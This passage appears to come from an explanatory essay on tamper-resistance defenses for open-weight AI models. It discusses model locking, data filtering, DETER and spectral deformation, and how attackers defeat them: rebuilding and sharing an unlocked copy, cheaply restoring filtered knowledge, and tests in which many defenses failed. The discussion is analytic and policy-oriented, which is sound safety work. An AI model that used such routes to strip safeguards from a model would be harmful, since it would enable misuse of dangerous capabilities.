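The increase applies each time someone fine-tunes the locked model. But a group could rebuild an unlocked copy once, with roughly as much work as the original locking took, and share it. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that this isn't easy, partly because an outsider lacks the developer's training data. Anyone who downloads the unlocked copy, however, avoids repeating that work.

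### Useful friction or false assurance

These defenses can help because few people who might misuse a model have unlimited money, skill and data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers filtering one of the most durable current defenses, but recommends combining it with other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* supports this view, since its models resisted much more fine-tuning than earlier models did, and kept that resistance after harmless fine-tuning. DETER suggests that developers can use pre-training to make such misuse harder still. Even spectral deformation would protect companies from mistakes, if they could accept a model they can't adapt.

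Critics can reply that a developer might publish a dangerous model because a paper reported impressive resistance. The TamperBench results strongly support this worry, because so many defenses failed once someone tested them properly. The $80 recovery of the protein models shows that filtering can also be undone cheaply when the missing data is easy to get. Even a large proportional increase in cost can leave fine-tuning cheap. If fine-tuning a model costs $50, making it 6.4 times as expensive raises the price to only $320.

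Both views can be right because they concern different adversaries. Tamper resistance helps most when the attacker is inexperienced and the missing knowledge is precise and hard to collect, and least when a skilled group already has the data or one person can do the work and publish the result. The security firm has capable staff, suitable computers and years of reports on how to break into networks. Tamper resistance might discourage it from adding virology knowledge to its copy of the model, but would do little to stop it from adding more hacking skills. A provider deciding whether to hand over the weights should therefore base its decision on the easiest successful attack known and assume that someone will eventually find an easier one.
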